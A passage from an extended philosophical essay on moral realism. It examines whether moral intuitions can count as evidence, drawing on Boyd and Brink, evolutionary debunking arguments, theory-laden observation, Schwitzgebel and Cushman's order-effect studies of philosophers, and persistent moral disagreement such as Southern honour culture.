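The same difficulty arises for Brink's second-order beliefs about the conditions in which people judge well. The caste society also has such beliefs. Its members trust elderly priests and justify that trust by citing the priests' long record of sound verdicts. This justification is circular, because they rely on elderly priests to determine whether the verdicts were sound.

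Brink's own conditions look less parochial, because almost everyone would prefer a judge who is calm, well informed and impartial. But impartiality still depends on a view about which differences between people matter. The priests would say that a judge who gave a priest and a labourer the same sentence had overlooked a relevant difference between them, much as we would say of a judge who gave a child and an adult the same sentence.

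Second-order beliefs are not completely isolated, because psychologists can test some of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, which found that the order and wording of moral cases influenced professional philosophers' verdicts. Neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect. Priests and egalitarians can agree that the order in which someone hears two cases doesn't affect what is right in either. To the extent that order determines a verdict, the verdict would be the same whatever the moral facts were, so its likelihood ratio moves towards 1.

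Experiments of this kind can discredit moral judgements much more easily than they can support them. Psychologists can show that a verdict responds to something irrelevant by testing a feature that everyone regards as irrelevant, but to show that it responds to what is relevant, they would have to know what makes acts right or wrong. A philosopher whose verdicts survived every test for order, wording and mood would be consistent, but someone with different moral views might be equally consistent.

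On Boyd's answer, a moral judgement is reliable if the right kind of causes produced it, whether or not the person who makes it knows what they were or believes the judgement is reliable. Similarly, a thermometer can be accurate even if its owner has no idea how it works. Two societies could then have equally coherent moralities although only one of them was isolated. In one, the needs of labourers might have no influence on what the priests believed about labourers, while the other revised its rules whenever it found that they were making people miserable. Boyd could say that the second society had contact with moral facts and the first did not.

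Outsiders could, at least in principle, test this by showing the priests convincing evidence that labourers are wretched and seeing whether any of the priests' judgements changed. If the priests gave up flogging, their judgements were responding to human needs. If they merely found a new defence of it, something else was sustaining the belief.

This would show whether the priests respond to needs, but it would not show that justice depends on needs rather than rank, and the priests would deny that it does. Boyd can say where to look for evidence that moral beliefs are not isolated, but only people who accept something like his account of goodness will recognise it as evidence.

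### Natural selection and moral truth

In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street argued that evolution poses a problem for moral realism. Such arguments start from the claim that natural selection shaped moral beliefs regardless of whether they were true. Cutter illustrates this claim in *From Moral Realism to Axiarchism* with the belief that parents have a duty to provide for their children. Ancestors who were not disposed to believe this presumably had fewer surviving children. That seems to explain why people hold the belief today, and the explanation would work equally well if there were no such duty. Cutter thinks similar explanations may cover the beliefs that free-riders are blameworthy and that people should return favours. Historians might even explain the spread of belief in human rights without assuming that anyone has such rights.

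This applies Harman's challenge to the origin of moral beliefs in general, and it gives the isolation objection a concrete mechanism. If selection would have produced the belief in parental duty whether or not it was true, then the belief has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even universal agreement adds no evidence that it is true.

Cutter separates two worries. The first is that if the causes of our moral beliefs had nothing to do with moral facts, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for those beliefs to be mostly right. The second is that if we can completely explain our moral beliefs without mentioning any moral truths, that may undermine the beliefs even if no coincidence was involved.

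An explanatory connection between beliefs and facts does not always remove the worry about coincidence. Suppose a thief guesses the combination of a vault and reads the secret documents inside. The documents explain what he now believes about them, but it was a huge coincidence that he got in.

For the opposite case, Cutter borrows an example about goblins from Dustin Crummett. All goblins have a strong intuition that there is a divine Judge who rewards and punishes everyone after death. They think this Judge exists necessarily but never acts in the world. They also know that evolution gave them the intuition because goblins are mischievous and would not cooperate without a fear of judgement. From their point of view, the belief could not easily have been false, since the Judge had to exist and evolution was bound to make them believe in him. Even so, they seem to have lost their reason for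 believing in him.

A naturalist can answer both worries about parental duty with Boyd's point that evolution may have equipped people to recognise real needs. Selection favoured parents who responded to their children's needs, because neglected children often died. If neglect is wrong because it harms children, the facts that make it wrong are part of the biological explanation, so it is no coincidence that parents recognise that neglect is bad.

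Almost everyone would agree that neglect is wrong for that reason, but selection presumably helped shape that conviction too. The priests could similarly argue that societies with firm ranks were orderly, that orderly societies outlasted their neighbours, and that justice consists in good order. They could then conclude that the process that gave people their respect for rank also made them good judges of justice. Each side relies on one of its own moral beliefs to explain why those beliefs are reliable.

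A naturalist could answer, as Boyd did when critics called his defence circular, that scientists are in the same position. But a scientist who uses her eyes to study eyesight can still discover things she did not expect, such as that people have a blind spot or misjudge colours under a coloured lamp. To be equally informative, a naturalist's account of moral judgement should identify some judgements that people find convincing but ought to distrust. The evolutionary account does this to some extent. It gives parents a reason to distrust their conviction that their own child should come first, since selection would have favoured such partiality whether or not it was fair to others.

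Cutter doubts that naturalism can remove both worries. His target is *metaphysical naturalism*, the view that nothing exists beyond the natural world and that this world has no built-in purpose. He notes that people can hold this view without thinking that moral facts are natural facts. Since he finds it almost impossible to doubt that torturing cats for fun is objectively wrong, he suggests giving up metaphysical naturalism instead. He would consider *axiarchism*, the view that the natural world is as it is partly because it is good for it to be that way. God might have arranged this, or it might be a basic truth with no further explanation. Evolution could then have produced creatures with reliable moral judgement because it is good for such creatures to exist.

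That would put moral beliefs in contact with moral facts, but Boyd and Brink would not want to accept it, because they hoped to explain moral knowledge with the resources of the sciences. Cutter presents his proposal as an exercise in wide reflective equilibrium, and he admits that it will not persuade anyone who is as firmly committed to metaphysical naturalism as to the belief that torturing cats is wrong.

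## Whether theory-laden observation in science vindicates moral intuition

The priests in the caste society have moral intuitions that reflect the theory of rank they grew up with. But scientists' observations also depend on theories they already accept. If physicists can learn from theory-laden observations, perhaps moral philosophers can learn from theory-laden intuitions.

### How theory affects observation

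People who call observation theory-laden may be making any of three claims.

- Theory shapes what people *perceive*. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and sees a hairline fracture, where her patient sees only grey smears.
- Theory shapes what a report *means*. When an electrician says that the voltage has dropped, someone who knows nothing about electricity doesn't learn what has happened.
- Theory shapes whether people *trust* a report. An astronomer throws out a night's measurements because she believes that warm air blurred the image.

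All three claims are plausible for moral intuitions too. Someone who grew up ignoring servants may not notice when a guest humiliates one. "He deserved the flogging" means little without some view of what people deserve. Brink's considered judgements get their credibility from beliefs about the conditions in which people judge well.

The claim about meaning is the least worrying. The electrician needs a theory to say that the voltage has dropped, but the theory doesn't settle whether it has. The claim about perception is more serious, because if theory determined everything people saw, they could never see anything that conflicted with it.

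The philosophers of science Norwood Russell Hanson and Thomas Kuhn stressed how much science depends on theory. Boyd counts both as constructivists about science, and describes Kuhn as holding that the theories scientists adopt largely constitute the reality they study. If Kuhn is right, theory-ladenness puts ethics and physics on the same footing only because scientists construct their facts too, which doesn't help a moral realist.

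Boyd describes this as one of two ways to bring scientific and moral knowledge together. He prefers the other, which is to show that moral inquiry is more objective than people think. He also notices that several standard arguments against moral realism resemble Kuhn's arguments against scientific realism, so a good answer to Kuhn might help moral realists too.

Part of the answer is that beliefs affect perception only to a limited degree. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, which point outwards on one line and inwards on the other. The line with inward-pointing arrowheads looks longer, even to someone who has measured both lines and knows they are equal.

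Jerry Fodor and Paul Churchland disagreed about how much such illusions prove. Fodor thought perception is largely unaffected by what a person believes, while Churchland stressed how far experience can change it. Both views have some support, since learning a fact about the two lines doesn't alter how they look, but years of practice did alter what the radiologist sees in an X-ray. In any case, people can see things that contradict their theories.

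The illusion also shows that an inaccurate appearance can survive contrary beliefs, because it persists even after the measurement has given us the correct belief.

### What keeps observations informative

A theory-laden observation can still be informative if it could contradict what the observer expects. Suppose a chemist is confident that a liquid will boil at 80 degrees. She needs a theory of how mercury expands to read her thermometer, but that theory doesn't determine how high the column will be when the liquid boils, so if the liquid boils at 74 degrees, she will find out.

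This safeguard fails when she tests the theory she uses to read the instrument. Suppose she tests whether mercury expands evenly as it warms by heating some and checking its expansion against a mercury thermometer. The expansion will look even whether or not it is, because the mercury in the thermometer expands the same way. She needs a thermometer that works differently, such as one that measures the pressure of a gas.

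According to Lenman, the philosophers Ian Hacking, Philip Kitcher and Peter Kosso have each proposed a test of this kind. Testing a claim by observation usually requires some further assumption that connects the two. Under the proposal, the evidence for this assumption must be adequately independent of the claim. The chemist may rely on as much theory as she likes, provided that her reasons for accepting it don't depend on what she is testing.

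Hacking's *Microscopes* discusses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that people do not really see through a microscope. We can see Jupiter's moons through a telescope, and we could in principle go there and look at them. But nobody can shrink to the size of a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, or see a blood platelet, a tiny cell that helps blood to clot, with the naked eye.

Biologists can still check one microscope against another. Suppose an electron microscope shows small dense bodies inside a platelet, which might be real or might be produced by the electron beam. A fluorescence microscope relies on different physics, forming its image from light given off by dyed parts of the cell. If it shows the same bodies in the same places, a mistake about electron beams is no longer a good explanation of both images.

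Suppose, for illustration, that each microscope shows the bodies 90% of the time if they are real and 10% of the time if they are not. A picture showing the bodies then has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the two microscopes go wrong for unrelated reasons, two such pictures, one from each, have a combined ratio of 9 × 9, or 81. But if the biologist takes the second picture with the electron microscope again, and any fault in the first picture would reappear, the second picture adds nothing and the ratio stays at 9.

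Two microscopes that rely on different physics can still produce the same error. If she prepares both samples with a chemical that makes the platelet's contents clump together, both microscopes will show clumps. Whether two instruments are independent enough therefore depends on which error she is worried about.

### The gap in the argument

The argument from theory-ladenness to moral intuition runs roughly as follows.

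1. Critics reject moral intuitions as evidence because intuitions depend on moral theories that people already accept.
2. Scientific observations also depend on theories that scientists already accept.
3. Scientific observations are good evidence all the same.
4. So a report can depend on accepted theory and still be good evidence.
5. So moral intuitions are good evidence.

The first three steps support the fourth, which is enough to answer anyone who rejects intuitions just because they are theory-laden. But it doesn't follow that moral intuitions are good evidence. If a friend says a restaurant must be bad because it is in a railway station, you can reply that one of the best restaurants in the city is in a railway station. That answers the objection, but it doesn't show whether your friend's restaurant is good.

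Many theory-laden reports are worthless. A palm reader needs a theory to see a long life in someone's palm, just as a radiologist needs one to see a fracture on a scan. The radiologist deserves more trust because she can see things she did not expect, and because surgery or another kind of scan can show whether she was right. Boyd avoids the mistake of treating theory-ladenness as sufficient by requiring the moral beliefs behind an intuition to be approximately true. Anyone who relies on theory-ladenness alone still has to show that moral intuitions are more like the radiologist's reports than the palm reader's.

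### The utilitarian who condemns the surgeon

Moral intuitions can contradict a person's theory. A utilitarian may accept that the surgeon's operation would have the best consequences, because nobody will find out about it and the five patients will live long and happy lives. Her theory then implies that he should operate, and she may say so in print. But when she pictures him picking up the knife, the operation may still seem wrong to her.

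Her intuition conflicts with her utilitarianism, so it is not just a product of that theory. It resembles the chemist's surprising thermometer reading in this respect. Thomson's cases challenge moral principles because people often have intuitions that conflict with the principles they hold.

The intuition could still come from another moral theory. A man who gave up his religion twenty years ago may feel guilty whenever he works on the Sabbath. The guilt conflicts with what he now believes, but it is hardly evidence of a divine command, since his childhood explains it well enough. Similarly, the utilitarian learned that people must not kill one another long before she read any moral philosophy. To treat her reaction as evidence, she would need some reason to think what she learned then was roughly right.

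She might instead say that her reaction is like the Müller-Lyer illusion, in that the operation still seems wrong although she knows it isn't. Her opponents would reply that the persistent intuition is evidence against her theory. Anyone can check whether the two lines in the illusion are equal by using a ruler, whose accuracy nobody doubts. The utilitarian and her opponents have no such test, because each would judge any proposed test partly by what it implied about the surgeon.

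### Zangwill on independence

Sturgeon and Brink argue that people can test moral judgements by observation, because they have observable consequences when combined with other assumptions. Lenman reports a 2008 reply by Nick Zangwill, who accepts that moral judgements have such consequences but points out that all kinds of nonsense do too. In his view, moral judgements fail the more demanding test that Hacking, Kitcher and Kosso proposed, because the evidence for the other assumptions isn't independent of the judgements.

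For example, suppose someone claims that a full moon curses every child born under it. If we assume that cursed people catch colds, it follows that Smith, who was born under a full moon, will catch colds. He does, but this is no reason to believe in the curse. We could find out that cursed people catch colds only by examining people we already knew to be cursed.

Moral predictions can have the same fault. Suppose a historian claims that slavery is unjust and assumes that unjust institutions provoke resistance. She predicts that slavery provoked resistance, and finds that it did. To support her assumption, she would have to list unjust institutions and see how people reacted to them. She needs moral judgements to make that list, probably including the judgement that slavery is unjust, which is the claim she is testing.

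She could improve the test by leaving slavery out at first. If she found that serfdom, debt bondage and apartheid each provoked resistance, and only then turned to slavery, her evidence for the assumption would no longer depend on her judgement about slavery. Zangwill can't fairly demand that it not depend on any other moral judgement either, because nobody expects physicists to test a claim without relying on any other physics.

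But her judgements about serfdom and apartheid probably come from the same moral education as her judgement about slavery. If that education misled her about injustice in general, it would have misled her about all three, like a chemical that spoils both of the biologist's samples. The priests could similarly list dozens of people who had shown disrespect for rank, find that most came to a bad end, and conclude that insulting a priest brings misfortune. But their teaching about rank would have determined who went on the list, and perhaps how the neighbours treated those people.

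The historian could also drop the word "unjust" from her assumption and say that hunger, whippings and forced separation provoke resistance. She can support this without making a moral judgement. But people would then learn from her test about the suffering, not the injustice, unless they already thought that injustice consists partly in such treatment.

### Aristotle and the aeroplane

Scientists can also defend their theory-laden methods by pointing to what they have achieved. Lenman doubts that moral philosophers can do the same. He imagines using a time machine to meet Plato and Aristotle and tell them about aeroplanes, light bulbs, computers and modern medicine. They would be astonished, and would conclude that there must be some truth in modern physics and chemistry, because even knowing hardly any mechanics, they could see that flying is difficult.

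Then their hosts tell them that slavery is now illegal almost everywhere and that democracy has spread. Aristotle, who approved of slavery, might not be much impressed by the first change, and Plato, who deplored democracy, would be appalled by the second. Both changes look like achievements mainly to people who already share modern moral views.

Lenman adds that history might have gone the other way. If people had come to like slavery more and more, and it had spread, their descendants would see this as a long period of moral progress. Almost any change in people's moral outlook seems like progress afterwards, because they judge it by the outlook they ended up with. So he thinks the success of moral inquiry can't support moral realism in the way that the success of physics supports scientific realism.

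Even if Aristotle disliked aeroplanes too, and thought that human beings belong on the ground, he would have to admit that the aeroplane was in the air and that its designers must have understood something about how to keep it there. He could also admit that abolishing slavery was difficult, but that would show him that the campaigners understood how to change the law, not that they were right about slavery.

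The contrast is less sharp where a moral view depends on factual claims. Aristotle defended slavery partly on the grounds that some people are by nature unable to direct their own lives. His hosts could tell him about formerly enslaved people who ran businesses, wrote books and governed towns. He ought to accept this as evidence whatever he thinks of abolition, and it would remove one of his reasons for approving of slavery. It wouldn't show him that it is wrong to enslave people who *can* direct their own lives, but he might already have believed that.

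### Measuring success by human needs

Boyd's theory suggests a better reply to Lenman. If goodness consists in meeting human needs, we can measure moral success by how well those needs are met. We could tell Aristotle how many children now survive, how long their parents live and how many people can read. He would not need modern moral views to understand that these children are alive or that keeping them alive is difficult.

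Chonabayashi (2012), in *A Defence of Metaphysical Ethical Naturalism*, develops an argument of this kind from Boyd's work. He claims that moral theories are empirically reliable, even though the people who build them rely on theoretical presuppositions. Following Boyd's argument for atoms, he then argues that the best explanation of this reliability is that there are natural moral properties, which the theories get approximately right.

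Chonabayashi judges whether consequentialism is reliable by considering its predictions about people's wellbeing, and he discusses both subjective and objective measures of happiness. He mostly uses imaginary societies to show how people could develop a moral theory empirically, and he acknowledges that a full defence would need real scientific research. The thesis therefore explains how one could show that ethics has been successful, but does not yet show it.

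Such research would be hard to do. Much of the fall in child deaths came from vaccines and clean water, so medicine and engineering deserve at least part of the credit. A researcher would have to find societies with similar technology but different moral ideas, and then show that the ideas caused any difference in outcomes.

Even a clear result would leave open the more important question of whether a theory that reliably predicts people's wellbeing is therefore a successful moral theory. That is true only if wellbeing is what morality is about, which the priests would deny. Someone who thinks the surgeon may not operate even to save five lives would also deny that more wellbeing always means more moral success. Chonabayashi defends consequentialism and virtue ethics in this way but has more trouble with deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results.

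According to Lenman, Boyd took a modest position on this in a later paper. He compared theories of the good to theories of chemical kinds, and said that a theory of the good shows people how to classify things *if* they want to achieve the aims of moral practice. Lenman replies that people could have many different aims, and that a realist has to explain what makes one correct. People rely on intuition most heavily when they argue about which aims to have. The success of moral practice can't show that those intuitions are reliable, because people are still arguing about what would count as success.

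Measuring people's needs can still help answer narrower questions, such as whether a teacher is right that a punishment is harming a child. If she is often right, her intuitions about what is good for children deserve some trust. Moral theorists also need to know whether training improves judgements about what people may do to one another.

### Experiments on professional philosophers

If moral intuition is trained judgement, we might expect philosophers who have spent years thinking about moral cases to judge them better than other people do. Psychologists can at least test whether irrelevant features of the questions influence philosophers less. When experiments showed that such features influenced ordinary people's verdicts, many philosophers replied with what is now called the *expertise defence*, which holds that the results don't apply to philosophers because they are experts.

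Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested this by presenting pairs of cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. One pair contrasted pushing a man in front of a runaway boxcar with using a switch to divert the boxcar towards him. Another contrasted harming someone with failing to help, and a third contrasted careless people who differed only in whether their carelessness had bad results. The order changed the philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's. Among philosophers who saw the push first, 73% rated pushing and switching as morally equivalent, compared with 54% of those who saw the switch first.

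The experiment also covered the *doctrine of double effect*, the principle that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. Someone who accepts it can explain why pushing the man is worse than throwing the switch. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw the switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw the push first. When the experimenters arranged two pairs of cases to shift opinion in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among those with a doctorate and a background in ethics, they were 62% and 29%, even though all of them had seen the same cases by then.

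This is awkward for reflective equilibrium. These philosophers seem to have followed the method, adjusting a principle to fit their judgements about cases. But the order of the questions had influenced those judgements, so it influenced the principle too.

The philosophers may have answered too quickly, or those with settled opinions may have been immune. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) therefore ran a second study with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated the switch case and either the push case or a "drop" case, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. They used a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. The table gives the average ratings for all participants.

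| Case | Rating when seen first | Rating when seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Among people who saw the push and the switch, 24% rated them the same if the switch came first and 45% if it came second. So at least a fifth of them would probably have answered differently if they had seen the cases in the other order. The effect was no smaller for philosophers who were familiar with trolley problems, claimed expertise on them, or said they already had a stable opinion. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the figures were 26% and 56%, a larger shift than among the other philosophers, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

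Half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question, and the instructions encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order influenced them just as much.

The wording of a question mattered even more. In one case, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. They can save 200 for certain, or take a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Another version describes the same options by how many people will die. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when they first read about people being saved, and 79% when they first read about people dying. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

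Unlike the first study, the second found that the order of the cases had no clear effect on whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect. 59% endorsed it after seeing the switch case first, and 62% after seeing the other case first. However, only 66 philosophers had been in conditions close to those of the first study and had not heard of such research, which is too few for a proper comparison. The evidence that order influences philosophers' verdicts about cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it influences their principles.

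*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) tested how five irrelevant differences in presentation affected moral philosophers and laypeople. The largest effect came from describing people as saved rather than as dying, a difference the 2015 study had also tested. Across all five, presentation influenced both groups. The effect was smaller for the philosophers, but not significantly so. In one case, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise that draws it towards a fisherman. Whether the question mentioned saving the five or killing the fisherman significantly affected the laypeople's answers but not the philosophers'. Wiegmann later acknowledged that the laypeople's result would not be significant after correcting for testing several effects at once.

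### What the experiments mean for trained judgement

A defender of intuition could say that order effects are sometimes reasonable. Someone who has just condemned the push may notice a similarity between the two cases that she would otherwise have missed, and revise her view of the switch. This explanation works well for newcomers but is less convincing for specialists, who have known both cases for years and could hardly have learned much from seeing them again.

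Perception has order effects as well. If you take your hand out of cold water and put it in lukewarm water, it feels hot. This doesn't show that people can't detect heat. We can check the water with a thermometer, and we know roughly when our sense of temperature will mislead us. Philosophers who have just changed their minds about the switch have no similar way to find out which of their two opinions was better.

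The results don't discredit all moral intuitions equally. People rated the push as bad in either order, and their ratings hardly changed. Ratings of the switch changed much more, with the average moving from slightly good to just on the bad side of neutral. Thomson's argument against Foot's principle relied on her judgement that a bystander may throw a switch, so her evidence was weaker than it seemed. The verdict on the surgeon may well be as stable as the verdict on the push, since both involve a direct attack on someone who was in no danger. But the Müller-Lyer illusion is stable too, so stability would not show that the verdict is correct.

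The experiments do not refute Boyd either, because philosophers may have had the wrong kind of training. A chemist's hunches improve because she keeps learning from experiments which ones were mistaken. A philosopher who misjudges a trolley case will never find out, and her colleagues may only teach her to defend the judgement more skilfully. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback might reduce bias where logic, reflection and familiarity did not. On Boyd's theory, we would expect better moral judgement from people who regularly see the effects of their decisions, such as experienced nurses, social workers and judges, but neither study was designed to test them.

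## Persistent moral disagreement

Chemists who read the same thermometer in good light will report nearly the same temperature, but thoughtful people may be evenly divided over whether it is wrong for a state to execute murderers, and remain divided after years of argument. Even professional philosophers, who know one another's arguments, disagree about whether pushing a man in front of a runaway boxcar is worse than using a switch to send the boxcar towards him.

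Critics of moral realism use this contrast to attack the comparison between moral judgement and observation. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Competent observers in good conditions mostly agree about what they observe.
2. Competent moral judges in good conditions often disagree about the same act.
3. The best explanation of the difference is that the observers are detecting one thing to which they all have access, and the moral judges are not.
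4. So moral judgements are not evidence of moral facts in the way that observations are evidence of physical facts.

The argument goes back to the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie, who claimed in *Ethics* (1977) that there are no moral facts. Mackie knew that scientists disagree too, but he thought they do so because they have to speculate from inadequate evidence. He attributed moral disagreement to people's different ways of life. He suggests, for example, that people come to approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round (the passage is reprinted in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout). He found this explanation easier to believe than the alternative, that societies perceive objective values but most of them do so very badly.

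As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out, Mackie's explanation is neutral about whether moral facts exist. Monogamy could be objectively better than polygamy even if people approve of it only because they grew up with it. The explanation matters more for whether their approval is evidence. If people in monogamous societies would approve of monogamy whether or not it was better, their approval has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it isn't evidence either way.

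Disagreement also limits how reliable the judges can be. If 60% of judges answer yes to a yes-or-no question with one right answer, at most 60% of them are right. If the average judge is equally likely to be right whichever answer is correct, her verdict has a likelihood ratio of at most 60/40, or 1.5. If the majority is wrong, the ratio is 40/60, or about 0.67. About six in ten of the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study endorsed the doctrine of double effect, so on these assumptions one philosopher's endorsement is weak evidence at best. If 98% of chemists agree that a liquid has boiled, the limit is 49. Agreement raises the limit but doesn't guarantee reliability, since the priests in the caste society all agree about rank and may all be wrong.

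Realists accept that people disagree about morality, but they question how much of the disagreement would remain if both sides were well informed, unbiased and reasoning carefully. Philosophers call a disagreement *radical* if it would survive even then. A disagreement that would disappear is not evidence against moral facts, because it can be explained by ignorance, bias or careless reasoning.

### Disagreements about the facts

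In his 1984 reply to Mackie, Brink claimed that people could in principle resolve genuine moral disputes by coherentist reasoning. They could often start with the non-moral facts. Two people may disagree about the death penalty because one thinks it prevents murders and the other doesn't. If they agreed about its effects, they might agree about the penalty.

Some apparent disagreements may not be disagreements at all. If people in one society accept polygamy and people in another condemn it, each group may be thinking only of its own circumstances. Both might share a principle, for example that marriage customs should leave nobody destitute, which could support polygamy where war has killed most of the young men and monogamy elsewhere.

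Boyd thinks that agreement about non-moral matters would remove almost all disagreement about the moral issues that come up in ordinary life. For him, these matters include human nature, how economies work, and whether there are gods and what they are like. If a Catholic and an atheist disagree about euthanasia, their disagreement may therefore be a non-moral one about God. Counting so much as non-moral makes Boyd's claim more plausible but also harder to check, because nobody has found two large groups who agree about God, human nature and economics and then asked them about euthanasia.

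In a 1954 study of the Hopi people of Arizona, the American philosopher Richard Brandt reported that the Hopi and white Americans differed in some basic moral attitudes. He thought differences in their non-moral beliefs could not explain this. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams has since criticised the study, arguing that an outsider who wants to show that two peoples agree on the facts has to know a great deal about what each believes, including beliefs they would never think to mention.

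### Honour in the American South

A more recent argument concerns two groups who speak the same language and live in the same country. Some kinds of violence are more common among non-Hispanic whites in the American South than in the North. In 1996, the social psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen attributed this difference to a *culture of honour* in the South, which permits a harsh response even to a minor insult. Many of the Europeans who settled there were descended from herders in places such as Scotland. A herder with a reputation for violent revenge was less likely to have his cattle stolen.

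John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in 2008 that this disagreement might well survive in ideal conditions. Suppose a northerner and a southerner see one man insult another in a bar. Both hear the insult, know that nobody is in danger, and know what a punch can do. The southerner may still think the insulted man is entitled to throw a punch, and it is hard to see what further fact would change his mind.

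A factual disagreement may explain why the southerner approves of punching a man who insults him and the northerner does not. The southerner may believe that a man who ignores an insult will soon face worse, and he may be right among neighbours who share his code of honour. He and the northerner could then both accept that people may do what they must to stop others from preying on them. We could test this by asking southerners about an insult that nobody else heard, from a stranger who is about to leave the country for good. If they still approved of the punch, a belief about deterrence would not explain why. Doris and Plakias acknowledge that their conclusion is tentative and that realists have other ways to explain the difference.

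The history that Nisbett and Cohen proposed is also awkward for realists, because it fits Mackie's account well. In that history, the code began as a way to protect cattle, and people who have never owned any still follow it. Boyd could answer that the code began as a response to a real need for security and that people failed to revise it when their circumstances changed. But then a southerner's intuition is evidence of what his ancestors needed rather than of what he is morally permitted to do now.

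*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* raises four objections to the idea that honour codes exist to deter attacks, and proposes instead that they regulate competitions for prestige. On this account, honour cultures differ from liberal ones more deeply than Nisbett and Cohen supposed, which in some respects supports Doris and Plakias's argument. But the essay notes that the principles of honour keep their appeal and seem morally plausible in certain contexts. For example, someone who would never fight a duel may still think less of a boxing champion who avoids every serious challenger. The essay concludes that the evidence supports pluralism rather than anti-realism. Pluralism is the view that there are several sound moral principles that don't reduce to one.

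Pluralism would explain why each side sees merit in its own principle, but it would not settle what the man in the bar should do. A pluralist who is also a realist has to say when honour matters more than restraint, or accept that sometimes there is no answer.

### People who have thought harder

Brink also responds to cases like this by arguing that most people have never thought systematically about their moral beliefs. Nisbett and Cohen's findings concern southerners as they are. Perhaps their code of honour would not survive years of bringing their judgements and principles into equilibrium.

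The reply is reasonable but difficult to test. Philosophers describe reflective equilibrium only vaguely and disagree about whether to use it, so it is hard to tell whether anyone has applied it competently. If Brink treated continued disagreement as proof that somebody had not thought hard enough, his claim that competent reasoners would agree could never turn out to be false.

This is why some critics concentrate on philosophers. Brian Leiter, for example, argued in 2014 from disagreements among people who have reflected on moral theory for most of their working lives. Utilitarians and followers of Immanuel Kant still dispute what makes an act right, and egalitarians and libertarians still dispute what justice requires. These philosophers know the relevant facts about equally well and have read each other's books.

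The British moral philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that it was too early to reject moral realism because of moral disagreement, since people had worked on ethics without religious constraints for only a short time. He thought it reasonable to hope for the sort of agreement that scientists eventually reached. Philosophers also agree more than their reputation suggests. Nearly all accept that pain is bad and that parents have a responsibility to care for their children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites studies that found clear majorities on several contested questions in applied ethics.

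Both moral agreement and moral disagreement are hard to interpret. If most philosophers who studied in similar departments share a view, that may reflect what those departments teach. Agreement among AI models is likewise not agreement among independent observers. Natural selection would also probably have led people to believe in parental duty whether or not the belief is true. But the disputes between Kantians and utilitarians are mostly about general theory, and scientists disagree about general theory too.

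### Interest and emotion

People often have something to gain from a moral belief. A landlord who thinks rent control is unjust and a tenant who disagrees may both be sincere. Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau have suggested that self-interest helps explain why there is more disagreement in ethics than in other subjects. Few people would have to change how they live because of a discovery about boiling points.

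If self-interest were the main cause of moral disagreement, people would agree much more when they have nothing at stake. But philosophers disagree about imaginary trolley cases, where they have nothing to gain, and their opinions depend partly on the order of the questions. Self-interest better explains old disputes about slavery and the divine right of kings.

Realists cite slavery as a case where people eventually agreed. They can say that the truth became easier to see once slaveholders had lost their power. Mackie's followers can explain the same change by saying that people stopped approving of slavery when they stopped living by it. To choose between these explanations, historians could look at people who turned against slavery while still profiting from it. If a planter freed his slaves at great financial loss, his way of life doesn't easily explain his decision. But his religion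 may have changed his mind, rather than anything he noticed about the enslaved.

Realists also blame emotion, but they have to be careful about which emotions they count as distortions. Boyd thinks people need sympathy to see how others are doing, so on his view someone who felt nothing would often judge worse. Anger can make a juror unfair, but it can also make her notice an injustice that everybody else has got used to. If realists wait to see which verdict an emotion supports before calling it a distortion, they have not explained the disagreement.

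### What to compare with what

Boyd compares moral inquiry with the politically controversial social sciences. Researchers there also depend on messy experiments that nobody designed, and class interests influence their conclusions. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory* (2019), Brink similarly thinks that we study human flourishing with the normal tools of the social sciences.

Economists have argued for decades about whether minimum wages reduce employment, and hardly anyone infers that there is no fact about it. But these economists can usually agree on how many people a restaurant employed last March, so they share a stock of observations even when they dispute the theory. Whether people who disagree about ethics also share such a stock depends on what counts as a moral observation.

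On Boyd's view, the observations are about human needs. A priest and an egalitarian can agree that a labourer's child is starving, although they disagree about what anyone owes the child. Their disagreement about rank is then like a dispute between economic theories, and the argument's second premise compares the wrong things. But this reply works only if goodness consists in meeting needs, because otherwise agreement about hunger is not agreement about morality.

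Brink can't make this reply so easily. He treats considered judgements about cases as the counterparts of observations, so when careful people disagree about throwing the switch, on his view they disagree about what they observe. He can point to the many cases where they agree, such as the surgeon case. He could also follow Rawls's 1951 proposal and collect only judgements that other competent judges share.

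Scientists similarly ignore a reading that no other laboratory can reproduce. But Rawls's filter guarantees that the remaining judgements agree, so their agreement is no evidence that the judges are reliable. The scientists' filter is more informative because the readings that pass it can still conflict with readings from a different kind of instrument.

The comparison with social science also affects how much agreement a realist should expect. The British philosopher David Wiggins held that if something is true, people will come to agree on it in favourable circumstances. Brink similarly claims that coherentist reasoning could settle genuine disputes. This is optimistic, because the priests' morality and ours might both be coherent, and then neither side would need to change its view.

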